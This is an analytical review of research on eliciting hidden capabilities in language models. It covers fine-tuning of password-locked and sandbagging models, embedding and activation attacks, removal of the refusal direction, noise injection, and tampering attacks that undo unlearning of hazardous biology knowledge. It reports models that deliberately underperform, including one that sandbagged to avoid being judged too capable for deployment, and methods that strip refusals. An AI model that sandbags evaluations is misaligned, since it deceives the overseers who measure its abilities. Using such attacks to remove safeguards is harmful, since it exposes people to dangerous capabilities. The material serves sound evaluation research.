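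Benign models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on the science questions. The small Llama model that the auditors used as a trusted reference gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test, and gained just as much when they trained it on a programming example instead. Most models, benign or not, became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Three benign models and one reference model are too few to estimate how often this happens. These improvements made the auditors' job harder, and even with training, the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly.

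A 10-point rise in a benign model's score after fine-tuning is a false alarm when testing for deliberate underperformance, but it is useful when estimating what the model can do, because it shows that the earlier score was too low, and the reason hardly matters. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on examples of the evaluation task before measuring dangerous capabilities, whether or not they suspect deliberate underperformance.

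The choice of training examples matters a great deal. The auditors also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. The models stopped refusing, but none improved on the tests, and most scores fell. Hofstätter and colleagues had found that such training could unlock even their circuit-broken programming model. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used training material much closer to the test, which may explain the difference. A model that has been trained only to stop refusing may therefore still have hidden capabilities.

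### From artificial locks to natural ones

Developers don't deliberately release password-locked models, so these results are useful only if fine-tuning works similarly on capabilities hidden for other reasons. Some evidence suggests that the ease of unlocking doesn't depend on the password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained one model to solve mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish with plain-text notation. The model had never seen a good solution in the Spanish format, yet fine-tuning on a few was enough to unlock it. Such a gap seems much more likely than a password lock to arise by accident.

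Another worry is that the lock may be easy to remove by fine-tuning because fine-tuning installed it. In support of this, training a locked model on a few of the weak policy's own poor answers slightly raised its score on two of the four tasks. Poor answers can't demonstrate good work, so the extra training presumably just disturbed the lock. Good demonstrations raised scores much more.

To test the worry directly, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with 18 million weights that were locked from the start of their training. The models' artificial task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. They needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned the task first and acquired the lock later, but all of them eventually unlocked with a small amount of data. It is reassuring that deeper locks required only a few times more data, but these models are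 much smaller than large language models and perform a much simpler task.

The harder objection is that the hidden behaviour in these models may be unusually easy to bring out. Just before locking a model, the experimenters trained a copy of it to do the task very well, and the locking then trained the model to give similarly good answers when the password was present. Good answers were therefore what the model was most likely to produce once it stopped giving bad ones. A model whose capability is hidden naturally has had no such training. The capability may be scattered among things the model picked up from its training text, and it may depend on context in more complicated ways than whether a password is present. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this, and say that their results are less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate underperformance, where the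 model has a good answer available and withholds it.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal may be harder to unlock than one trained to underperform automatically, although it may be easier to catch if it has to reason about the plan in writing. A sufficiently capable model might also be able to influence the outcome of its own training, but none of these experiments tested for this. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to simulate a developer who works to make a model resist fine-tuning.

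For these reasons, a method's failure in these tests is more informative than its success. If anti-refusal training can't unlock Cedar, which has a simple lock and a capability close to the surface, an evaluator has little reason to trust it on an unfamiliar model. Fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task itself has unlocked the models in these studies, including the circuit-broken ones, at sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights. It is the best method anyone has tested in this way, but it has succeeded only on the easier cases.

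### When the model is better than its teachers

The successes with demonstrations also depended on a teacher that could do the task at least as well as the model with the hidden capability could. For the programming task, Greenblatt and colleagues kept only problems that GPT-4 could solve and had GPT-4 supply the demonstrations. For MMLU, they used the answer key. Taylor and colleagues used a Claude model much stronger than the models under audit.

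Developers testing their most capable model may have no stronger model to provide answers. Human experts can provide them for a while, but the model may surpass them too on some tasks, where underestimating it could be particularly harmful. The closest thing to evidence is the experiment with Llama-7B as the teacher. It suggests that the evaluator would get a score somewhat above the teacher's level but well below the model's, and would see no sign in the data that the score was too low.

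Fine-tuning on demonstrations can even lower a strong model's score. Taylor and colleagues note that models trained to reason at length often develop their own style of reasoning, which fine-tuning on another model's answers could disrupt. For open-ended work such as scientific research, there may be no excellent demonstrations to train on.

Reinforcement learning can extend the method beyond the best available teacher, but only where the grading is reliable. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but judging a research plan or the advice in a long biology protocol is much harder. Reinforcement learning with an unreliable grader will train the model to produce whatever gets high ratings. In one of the programming experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the correctness check with another model's rating of the code. Learning sped up at first, but the code eventually got worse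 because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

Without good demonstrations or a reliable grader, an evaluator can only train the model on other tasks and hope that the effect carries over. It did for Cedar, which underperformed on many kinds of task. Training it on one example of a science question raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and training it on a reasoning puzzle raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score.

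## Attacks on embeddings and activations

Fine-tuning works best when someone can supply good answers or grade them reliably, and it changes the model being tested. An evaluator can instead keep the weights fixed and search for a change to the activations that makes the model answer correctly. Some versions of this attack don't require the evaluator to have any correct answers.

### Searching for a perturbation

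A network can be split in two at some layer. The first part, *f*, turns a prompt *x* into vectors, and the second part, *g*, turns those vectors into probabilities for the text that follows. The model normally computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), but in a latent-space attack it computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), where δ is the perturbation. If the split is directly after the embedding table, this is an embedding attack. If it is later, this is an attack on a hidden layer.

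The evaluator picks a desired answer *y* and measures the loss *L*, which is minus the log-probability that the model gives to *y*. The lower the loss, the more probable the answer. The attack is then an optimisation problem:

minimise *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ε is the maximum length the evaluator allows. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss, but by adjusting the weights in *f* and *g*.

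The standard way to solve the problem is projected gradient descent. The evaluator starts with δ at or near zero, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ. The evaluator then takes a step of size α in the direction that lowers the loss:

δ ← δ − α∇*L*.

If the new perturbation is longer than ε, the evaluator shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the "projection" in the method's name. With ε = 2, a perturbation of (3, 4), which has length 5, would shrink to (1.2, 1.6). The evaluator repeats the cycle until the loss stops falling.

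The limit ε on the perturbation's size matters because a large enough perturbation can overwrite what the model has computed about the question. With a small ε, most of that computation survives, so a correct answer is more likely to depend on it. But there is no natural value for ε, and some researchers set no limit at all. A score under a latent-space attack is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how large the perturbation could be.

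### How it differs from prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt can only put one of a fixed set of vectors, the token embeddings, at each position. The model gpt-oss-120b has 201,088 of these vectors in a space of 2,880 dimensions. An attack on the embeddings can use any point in that space, including those that don't correspond to a token.

Searching over embeddings is much easier than searching over text. Swapping one token for another is a discrete change, so a gradient only roughly predicts which swap will help. With embeddings, an evaluator can adjust thousands of continuous numbers at once by following the gradient. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) reported in *Soft Prompt Threats* that their embedding attacks got a model to start complying about ten thousand times faster than comparable searches over text. Che and colleagues also found that their tampering attacks needed less computation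 than the best input-space attacks.

The attack is also stronger because an embedding gives the attacker far more bits to control than a choice of token does. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much of a model's output an attacker could dictate word for word. In a model with 70 million weights, the attacker had to replace about eight prompt tokens to dictate one output token, but could dictate about 24 output tokens by perturbing the embedding of a single prompt token. Per bit controlled, the strength of the two attacks was within a factor of two.

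Perturbing a model's embeddings or activations can put it in a state that no text would produce, so it may reveal knowledge that the evaluator's prompts missed. It may also trigger behaviour that no prompt could, and so overstate what the public can make the model do if they can only use it through prompts.

Unlike fine-tuning, a latent-space attack leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the perturbation δ restores the original model. A perturbation can also hold far less new knowledge. At one position in gpt-oss-120b it consists of 2,880 numbers, while full fine-tuning can adjust 116.8 billion parameters. A higher score is therefore less likely to come from the attack teaching the model the subject.

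### Embeddings, hidden layers, directions and noise

The methods in use mostly go back to four papers from 2024, which tested models that are now obsolete.

Schwinn and colleagues attacked embeddings by placing freely chosen vectors, with no limit on their size, after the unchanged question. One target was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 55 questions about the books, the original model got 34.5% right and the unlearned one got 3.6%. The attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%.

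These three scores aren't comparable, so they don't establish that the attack recovered almost all of the knowledge. The first two come from a single try per question. The third counts a question as solved if the right answer appears in any of many replies, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 replies per question without perturbing anything, they got 27.8%. The attack solved only about two more of the 55 questions than repeated sampling did. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, but much weaker evidence that finding it required an embedding attack.

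Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the bounded attack described above to hidden layers, but only at prompt positions. They found that perturbing several layers at once usually worked better than perturbing one. They used the attack to build a defence, repeatedly searching for a perturbation that made the model misbehave and then training the model to behave well despite it. In Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of one automated prompt attack from 20% to 1%, while ordinary refusal training cut it to 4%.

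In 2025, Che et al. and O'Brien et al. used the same kind of latent-space attack for measurement. Developers can also train a model against these attacks, so it may resist them and still be open to others. Che et al. tested an unlearning method called RMU with and without this extra training. Their best tampering attack brought the WMDP-Bio score back to 57% for the model without the training and 64% for the model with it. If a developer has trained a model against latent-space attacks, the failure of such an attack is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

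Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, didn't search for a perturbation with gradients. They averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted:

**r** = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

Adding **r** to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body. Removing the part of each activation **x** that lies along **r** sharply reduced refusals in 13 open models with up to 72 billion weights. If **u** is **r** scaled to length 1, the new activation is **x** − (**u** · **x**)**u**.

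The same refusal direction works for every prompt, so it can't contain the answer to any particular question. But removing it helps an evaluator only when the low score comes from refusal. The method can be applied to weights as well as activations, because Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, describes two results from 2025 that complicate the earlier idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has stopped it from refusing. Researchers still use the original method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026),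 for instance, extracts the refusal direction from two newer models to study how they handle WMDP questions.

The crudest method is to add random noise. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) adds it to the weights, so it isn't strictly a latent-space attack, but the idea carries over to activations. Noise should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability, in which case the score rises. The evaluator needs no gradients, and needs correct answers only to grade the test.

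They tried about a hundred noise levels, with five random draws each, and divided the best score by the score without noise. This ratio ranged from about 1.2 to 10 for models told to answer wrongly, and from 1.0 to 1.14 for models that weren't underperforming. Ratios slightly above 1 may be luck, since each one uses the best of hundreds of scores. The very large ratios partly reflect low starting points, since a model that rises from 7% to 70% has a ratio of 10. The most interesting case is Mistral Large, which underperformed without being told to after it was given a note that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Noise raised its score by about half.

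Noise has mostly worked less well in later tests. When Taylor and colleagues tried it on Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.09 on the tests where the models underperformed and 1.04 where they performed well. Scores often rose even with the password in the prompt. Taylor and colleagues concluded that noise can't reliably distinguish sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation. The ratio was typically about 2 in models that were only instructed to underperform, so the method seems to depend on the underperformance being shallow. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested adding noise to one layer's activations in models trained to keep a secret. Auditors who received the resulting replies were not significantly better at finding the secret.

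### Putting the answer into the model

The main objection to an optimised perturbation is that it can supply the answer itself. If the evaluator searches for a perturbation δ that makes the model print "C", and the model then prints "C", we can't tell from that output whether the model already had the relevant knowledge. Researchers call this answer-forcing.

Fort's experiments show how easily an attack can make a model print text it could not have known. He chose strings of random tokens as targets and optimised a perturbation to make the model print them exactly. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, perturbing the embedding of a single prompt token was enough to make the model print about 120 random tokens with a 50% success rate.

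He also tested what happens when one perturbation has to work on several prompts, each with its own target. The longest target that the attack could still force about half the time followed a simple rule:

*t* = κ*fa*/*n*.

In this formula, *a* is the number of perturbed positions, *f* is the fraction of each vector that the attacker may change (above, *f* meant the first part of the network), *n* is the number of prompts, and κ is a constant for the model, roughly 120 for Pythia-1.4B. The perturbation has a fixed capacity that is divided among the prompts, so with eight prompts, one position can control about 15 tokens for each.

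Suppose a model knows no biology and we test it on 64 four-option questions. If we fit a separate perturbation to each question, each perturbation only has to make the model produce a single letter. The model can then score 100%, so the score doesn't measure its knowledge.

Requiring one perturbation to work for all the questions makes it harder to encode the answers in the perturbation, but 64 questions are far too few to prevent this. There are 4⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ possible answer keys, so a perturbation needs only 128 bits to store the right one. Fort's 120 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 50,000, amount to roughly 1,900 bits. If his rule holds well beyond the eight prompts he tested, a perturbation at a single position can store almost fifteen times as many bits as the answer key requires.

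The solution is to score the perturbation on questions that weren't used to find it. A perturbation that only encodes the answers to the first 64 questions won't help the model answer the next 868. If the model scores 100% on the questions used for fitting and 26% on the new ones, the perturbation has memorised the answers, whereas scores of 65% and 60% would mean that it works on biology questions in general. This is how Che and colleagues used the 64 questions they had set aside.

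Schwinn and colleagues also kept the answers out of the optimisation, so that the perturbation couldn't supply them. They searched for a perturbation that made the model begin with an affirmative reply, which they had checked didn't reveal the answer. On TOFU, a set of made-up facts used to test unlearning, the target was always "Sure, the answer is". The overlap between the unlearned models' replies and the correct answers still rose from under 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, although some of the rise may again come from counting the best of several replies. An evaluator without good demonstrations could still use this method, but a model can say "Sure, the answer is" and then make something up.

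In their Harry Potter experiment, universal perturbations also worked better than individual ones. The best universal attack reached 30.9% and the best individual attack 25.5%. They think the individual perturbations overfitted, making the model produce the opening phrase but not the fact that should follow. A universal perturbation fitted on a quarter of the questions scored 28.6% on the rest, so its success wasn't limited to the questions used in the search.

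### When multiple-choice and fill-in tests disagree

Held-out questions rule out a memorised answer key, but not a trick that can be applied to any question. Fort's 120 tokens amount to less than a hundred words of English. That is too little to teach virology but ample for a rule such as "choose the longest option", which scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

O'Brien and colleagues ran into this problem with models that should have had almost nothing to elicit. They had trained these models, with 6.9 billion weights each, from scratch on text from which they had removed documents about the relevant biology. They then fitted universal perturbations on 32 questions and tested them on others. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed on the fill-in version, where the model rates each possible answer separately without seeing the others.

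Their tentative explanation is that the perturbation made the models better at answering multiple-choice questions through shortcuts that carry over from one question to the next. Knowledge of biology should help whether or not the options appear together, but shortcuts that depend on comparing the options can only help when they do.

The multiple-choice results came from the stricter set of 868 questions. O'Brien and colleagues made this set by removing the 405 questions that all three of their test models answered correctly from the options alone, but they kept questions that only one or two of the models guessed. On the full benchmark of 1,273 questions, the three models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the options, so the best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, still got about 34% of the remaining 868 right.

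Before any attack, the more heavily filtered of their models scored 35% on those 868 questions, about as well as Llama 3.3 did without seeing the questions. The comparison isn't exact, because Llama 3.3 is much larger and knows plenty of biology, which may help it spot implausible options. But it shows that a score ten points above chance on the stricter set needn't reflect any knowledge of what the question asks. A perturbation that made a model better at exploiting the options could raise the score further.

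Another possible explanation is that the perturbation helped the model use partial knowledge that the fill-in test was too hard to reveal. Filtering leaves general biology in the training text and may miss some relevant documents. A model trained on that text might know enough to pick the right answer from four options, but not enough to rate it highly on its own. The unfiltered model did better on the fill-in test than the filtered models, which scored at chance, so the test can detect solid knowledge, but it could still miss weaker knowledge.

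I find the shortcut explanation more likely, mainly because the benchmark has so many shortcuts. An evaluator could test it by giving the attacked model only the answer options, without the questions. If the score hardly falls, the perturbation is not recovering knowledge of the answers. The evaluator could also fit the perturbation on multiple-choice history questions and see whether it raises the biology score too. If it does, it has probably improved the model's test-taking.

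The same doubt applies to latent-space attacks on unlearned models when the only test is multiple choice. An attack could raise accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio benchmark from 26% to 45% just by making the model always pick the longest option, even if the evaluator used new questions. Scores well above 55% are harder to dismiss, because none of the three models that were given only the options scored that high, although a perturbation optimised to exploit the options might do better. Gains from shortcuts also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the shortcuts don't help it answer open questions about biology, which have no options to choose from.

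## In what sense the result is an upper bound

Che and colleagues tested unlearning methods including Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which trains a model to respond to the unwanted subject as if it knew nothing about it. After this training, their Llama model scored 24% on WMDP-Bio. The best of five prompt attacks raised the score to 38%, and the best of six tampering attacks raised it to 71%. A cautious evaluator might report 71% as an upper bound, but "upper bound" could mean several things here.

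### Three things the score might bound

A *prompt bound* is the claim that no prompt could get the unaltered model above 71%. An *attacker bound* is the claim that nobody with a stated attack budget could get the model above 71%, even by changing its weights. A *weights bound* is the claim that nobody starting from these weights could get above 71%, however much data and training they used.

The weights bound is almost certainly false. With enough biology texts and computing power, an attacker could probably teach biology to a model of this size even if it had never encountered the subject. If we put no limit on the attacker's resources, the only safe bound is 100%.

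The score doesn't establish an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve either. Anyone with the same data and computing power could repeat the attack and get 71%, so 71% is a lower bound for that attacker. A more skilled attacker might do better with the same resources.

The prompt bound is the most promising of the three because the evaluator can do things that the attacker can't. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can more easily justify a claim about misuse if they have advantages over malicious users, such as being able to fine-tune the model. If someone steals the weights, the evaluator loses this advantage and needs an attacker bound instead.

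Some researchers also use "upper bound" for the best performance they can get out of a system. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) says that finding the upper bound of what AI agents can achieve is a pressing objective, and suggests that people help an agent past obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Such help is a sensible way to get a high score, but the best score found is only a lower bound on the best score possible. Che and colleagues mostly use the more accurate term "conservative estimates".

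### The argument and its gap

Let *q* be the best score that an evaluator found with prompts, and *Q* the best score that any reasonable prompt could produce. Let *m* be the best score found by tampering, and *M* the best score that any tampering attack could produce. An evaluator can try only some of the possible prompts and attacks, so *q* ≤ *Q* and *m* ≤ *M*.

The argument for a prompt bound also depends on the premise that, for any prompt, some change to the weights or activations could reproduce its effect. If this premise is true, then *M* ≥ *Q*.

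However, the evaluator has measured *m*, not *M*. Both *m* and *Q* are at most *M*, so either could be larger. Suppose the best possible tampering attack would score 80% and the best possible prompt 60%. An evaluator whose tampering attack scored 50% would underestimate what a prompt could do by ten points, even though every premise of the argument was true. *m* is an upper bound on prompting only if *m* ≥ *Q*, so the evaluator's attack has to do at least as well as a prompt that nobody has found.

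One version of the inclusion premise is trivially true. Anyone who can change the weights can also leave them unchanged and use the best prompt, so prompting and tampering together can't do worse than prompting alone. This is a reason to try both and report the higher of *q* and *m*, although it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know the best prompt.

Prompts raised the original Llama model's score further than tampering did (75% against 71%), so the gap is real. An evaluator who had relied on tampering would have reported a "bound" that a known prompt exceeded. The same could conceivably happen with the ELM model. A prompt that completely cancelled the unlearning and helped the model as much as the best prompt helped the original would bring it to 75%. Nobody has found such a prompt, and there may not be one, but the argument doesn't rule it out.

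Evaluators can bring *m* closer to *M*, but never above it, by trying more attacks. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing whether refusal training survives tampering, runs varied attacks under many settings and counts the worst result.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that no behavioural test can establish a ceiling on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates. In his formal framework, a pass shows that a model can tell apart at least the inputs that its evaluator can tell apart. It never shows that the model can't make finer distinctions, because a model that can make them can always act as though it can't. He also notes that if we are testing the bare model, fine-tuning produces a different agent. By this reasoning, 71% is an ordinary measurement of the fine-tuned model, and we need another premise to conclude anything about the model before fine-tuning.

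### Where tampering includes prompting

For attacks on embeddings, the inclusion premise holds because the vectors an attack may choose include the embeddings of real tokens. An attack on 20 positions can thus reproduce every 20-token prompt exactly. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) therefore describes optimised embeddings as strictly more expressive than a prompt made of real words.

This requires the attack to cover at least as many positions as the prompt does and to move the vectors far enough. Che and colleagues' embedding attack met neither condition. They perturbed one fixed opening sentence of about a dozen tokens and limited the size of the perturbation, so the attack couldn't reproduce a long prompt, or a short one whose embeddings lay outside the limit.

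An attack on a single hidden layer may not be able to reproduce the effect of every prompt either. Suppose an evaluator changes the vectors at the prompt's positions in layer 5. Attention in the earlier layers has already copied information from the unchanged prompt to later positions, and the attack can't remove it. Li and Liang avoid this problem by optimising the vectors at every layer, which they describe as more expressive than changing the embeddings alone.

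Even if an attack could reproduce any prompt, the search might not find the best perturbation. When Li and Liang optimised their vectors directly, training was unstable and performance fell slightly. They instead trained a smaller set of vectors together with a large network that computes the full-sized vectors from the smaller set. An evaluator can start the embedding search from the best known prompt and keep the best result. This ensures that *m* is at least *q* on the questions used in the search, but *m* may still be below *Q*.

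Embedding attacks have another advantage over fine-tuning for estimating what prompts can do. *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a paper on teaching models new skills through optimised vectors, cites theoretical work on when such vectors can succeed. Informally, the task can't be too different from what the model saw in pre-training, because the weights must already contain the circuits needed to solve it. Prompts have the same limitation, but fine-tuning can change the circuits.

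For fine-tuning, the inclusion premise is harder to establish. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a change to the weights can reproduce a prompt's effect on a single token. In each layer, the output of attention goes into the second part of the layer, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Suppose that at some token of the question, attention produces the vector **a** without the prompt and **a** + **d** with it. We get the same result if we remove the prompt and add this to the matrix:

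ΔW = (W**d**)**a**ᵀ / ‖**a**‖².

With single numbers instead of vectors, and W = 3, *a* = 2 and *d* = 1, the prompt changes the product from 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 3 = 9. The formula gives ΔW = 3 × 1 × 2 / 4 = 1.5, and (3 + 1.5) × 2 is also 9. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) proves a version of this result for any token and any layer, in networks where each layer adds its output to its input, as real models do.

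However, ΔW depends on **a** and **d**, which vary from token to token, but fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all tokens. A fixed change to a matrix with *k* columns can reproduce arbitrary effects on at most *k* tokens with independent vectors **a**. In a model like gpt-oss-120b, *k* would be 2,880, while a test of 868 questions contains tens of thousands of tokens. So the theorem doesn't show that one fine-tuned model could do everything a prompt does across a whole test.

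The premise may still be true in practice, because a fine-tuned model can get the same score without reproducing the prompt's effect on every token. An evaluator who knew a good prompt could train the model on the answers it gives with that prompt, until it gave similar answers without the prompt. But the evaluator can't do this for prompts that nobody has found, which are the ones that matter here, so only experiments can support the claim that a fine-tuned model's score is an upper bound on what prompting can achieve.

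### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues justify tampering attacks with a principle from safety engineering. Engineers test safety-critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect in use, and design buildings to withstand several times their intended load. By the same principle, evaluators should attack a model in ways that its users cannot.

This is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to treat the result as a bound. A floor that holds three tonnes will also hold one tonne spread out in the same way, but attacks on a language model have no such ordering. A model that resists fine-tuning will resist every prompt only if the fine-tuning attack would have exploited every weakness that a prompt could exploit. That depends on the inclusion premise and the quality of the search.

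A closed model that reaches 71% after fine-tuning might never exceed 38% for anyone who can only prompt it. A developer who plans for 71% may add unnecessary safeguards, but one who plans for 38% may release a model that turns out to be dangerous. Planning for the higher number makes sense when the second mistake would be much worse.

Stephen Casper, who worked on the experiments with Che, goes further in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (2025). He proposes that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a closed model. He says that such fine-tuning has brought out harmful capabilities at least as well as any other method, so a model that resists it should resist prompts too. At the time, he estimated that the best available resistance lasted for dozens of training examples.

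### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model at evenly spaced points throughout each training run. They also included one model published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

The unlearning score measures how much biology knowledge a model lost and how much general ability it kept. It is the drop in WMDP-Bio minus the drop in general ability, divided by 45 points, the gap between the original model's 70% and random guessing. A perfect method would score 1. The best ELM model lost 46 points on WMDP-Bio and about 3 points of general ability, so it scored (46 − 3) / 45, or about 0.95.

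Of the five prompt attacks, two used gradients to choose tokens, one favoured text the model finds likely, one had another language model repeatedly rewrite the prompt, and one used a prompt written by hand. Two of the six tampering attacks perturbed the embeddings or a hidden layer. One pruned the model by setting the least important 15% of its weights to zero. Another, called benign fine-tuning, trained the model on Wikipedia text with no special connection to biology. The last two trained it on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other full fine-tuning.

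The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and for the version with the highest unlearning score from each of seven methods. The eighth method, TAR, resisted tampering better but badly damaged the model.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
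| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

For the seven unlearned models, the best tampering attack scored 23 to 40 points higher than the best prompt attack. On 64 of the 65 models tested, the better of the two attacks that trained on biology papers scored at least as high as the best prompt attack.

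Some of the gain may come from knowledge that the biology papers added. This matters less for a prompt bound than for an estimate of residual knowledge, because new knowledge raises *m* and so makes the bound more cautious, though also looser.

The evaluators knew all five prompt attacks, so these are an imperfect substitute for attacks nobody has thought of. AISI therefore contributed a private prompt attack that only the authors affiliated with it could see. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models, which leaves five exceptions instead of one. This is probably the most relevant result for an evaluator worried about unknown prompts.

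The paper's results show that fine-tuning attacks overestimate how well prompts will succeed. The attacks are conservative because they therefore underestimate the model's robustness to prompts. The paper's list of contributions mistakenly states that they can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness" to prompts.

The fine-tuning attacks were also quick. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, although the appendix lists some runs of 25 and 50 steps. They also report that a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. By comparison, the two gradient-guided prompt searches ran the model thousands of times.

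### Common weaknesses and prediction

Che and colleagues also examined whether the different attacks exploit the same weaknesses. They made a table of how much each attack raised each model's WMDP-Bio score, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the columns that account for most of the variation in the table. Three combinations accounted for 89% of it, which suggests that the eleven attacks work in related ways.

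Some of this overlap would occur whatever the mechanism. A model saved early in its unlearning run has lost little knowledge, so no attack can recover much, and the attacks' results will seem similar. Che and colleagues reduced this effect by giving less weight to models with low unlearning scores. The most important scale separated the two attacks that trained models on biology papers from all the others, which is a bigger problem for the prompt bound. The attacks that give the most cautious estimates therefore seem to be the least like prompt attacks.

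They also tested whether tampering results help predict how well the most successful prompt attack does on a model. They fitted the prediction on seven unlearning methods and tested it on the eighth, for each method in turn. With four attacks as predictors, the fit was 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks and 0.77 when they didn't. This figure is labelled *r* in the main text, but the comparison in the appendix is in terms of *R*², the share of the variation explained. If it is *r*, the share rises from 59% to 69%, and if it is *R*², from 77% to 83%. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of how well prompt attacks do on average.

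Prompts tended to raise the score more on models where pruning or benign fine-tuning also raised it more, and the same was true of AISI's private attack. Pruning and benign fine-tuning could therefore help an evaluator rank models by how vulnerable they are to prompts. An evaluator who wants a cautious upper estimate for one model should instead fine-tune that model on the subject being tested.

### How far the pattern extends

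The result on 64 of 65 models compares *m* with *q*, not with *Q*. It shows that fine-tuning beat the prompts people had found, and better prompts could produce more exceptions. The comparison with AISI's attack suggests this, as does an experiment with Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Che and colleagues tried Cascade on models trained to refuse harmful requests. Their tampering attacks tended to do better on the models where Cascade did better, but generally didn't outperform it.

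The 65 models aren't independent tests, because they all come from one model with 8 billion weights and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs. Counting each method once gives eight cases. Even if fine-tuning had won in all eight, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as 31% at the 95% confidence level. Che and colleagues acknowledge that other models may behave differently, and warn against reading their *p* values as formal tests.

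The refusal experiments covered only nine models, all variants of the same Llama model. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the five ordinary prompt attacks on all but one, an "uncensored" model that its makers had trained to comply with every request. Prompts also did better on WMDP-Bio with the original Llama model, which had not been made to unlearn any biology, so again there was nothing for an attack to undo. Perhaps fine-tuning does better mainly because it removes suppression, and prompts may do as well or better when there is none. This is only a guess from two cases, but evaluators often don't know whether a capability has been suppressed, which is another reason to try both methods.

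The estimates may not carry over to other tests of the same subject either. Che and colleagues also gave the models a biology test from AISI, and scores on it correlated with scores on WMDP-Bio (*r* = 0.64). After they accounted for this correlation, the success of most tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio was of little use for predicting scores on the AISI test. They conclude that tampering can be informative about other attacks but not necessarily about other tasks.

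They also cite evidence that attacks with similar results can work differently inside the model. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two fine-tuning attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an old 32-layer model. One trained the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and the other on examples that changed how it described itself. Each raised the average harmfulness of its answers from about 1 to 4.5 on a five-point scale.

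Leong and colleagues then tested whether they could tell from the activations if a request was harmful. In the original model they could, from about layer 14 onwards. After the attack with harmful examples, this became much harder beyond layer 19. After the other attack, the signal was almost unchanged, although the model complied just as readily.

They didn't study prompt attacks, so their results don't show that prompts and fine-tuning exploit different weaknesses. But if two kinds of fine-tuning can differ this much, a defence might block fine-tuning and still leave a weakness that prompts can exploit. This is more likely if a developer trains the model specifically to resist fine-tuning, and a low score after a fine-tuning attack would then be a poor guide to what prompts could elicit.

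A simpler cautious estimate for an unlearned model is the original model's best score, which assumes that the unlearning achieved nothing. For the Llama models that is 75%, higher than every score in the table, and it requires no attack on the unlearned versions. A tampering attack improves on this estimate only if it gives a considerably lower number, such as the 57% for RMU. But a low number might also mean that the attack was weak, so the gap between *m* and *Q* matters most for the low results that would be most useful.

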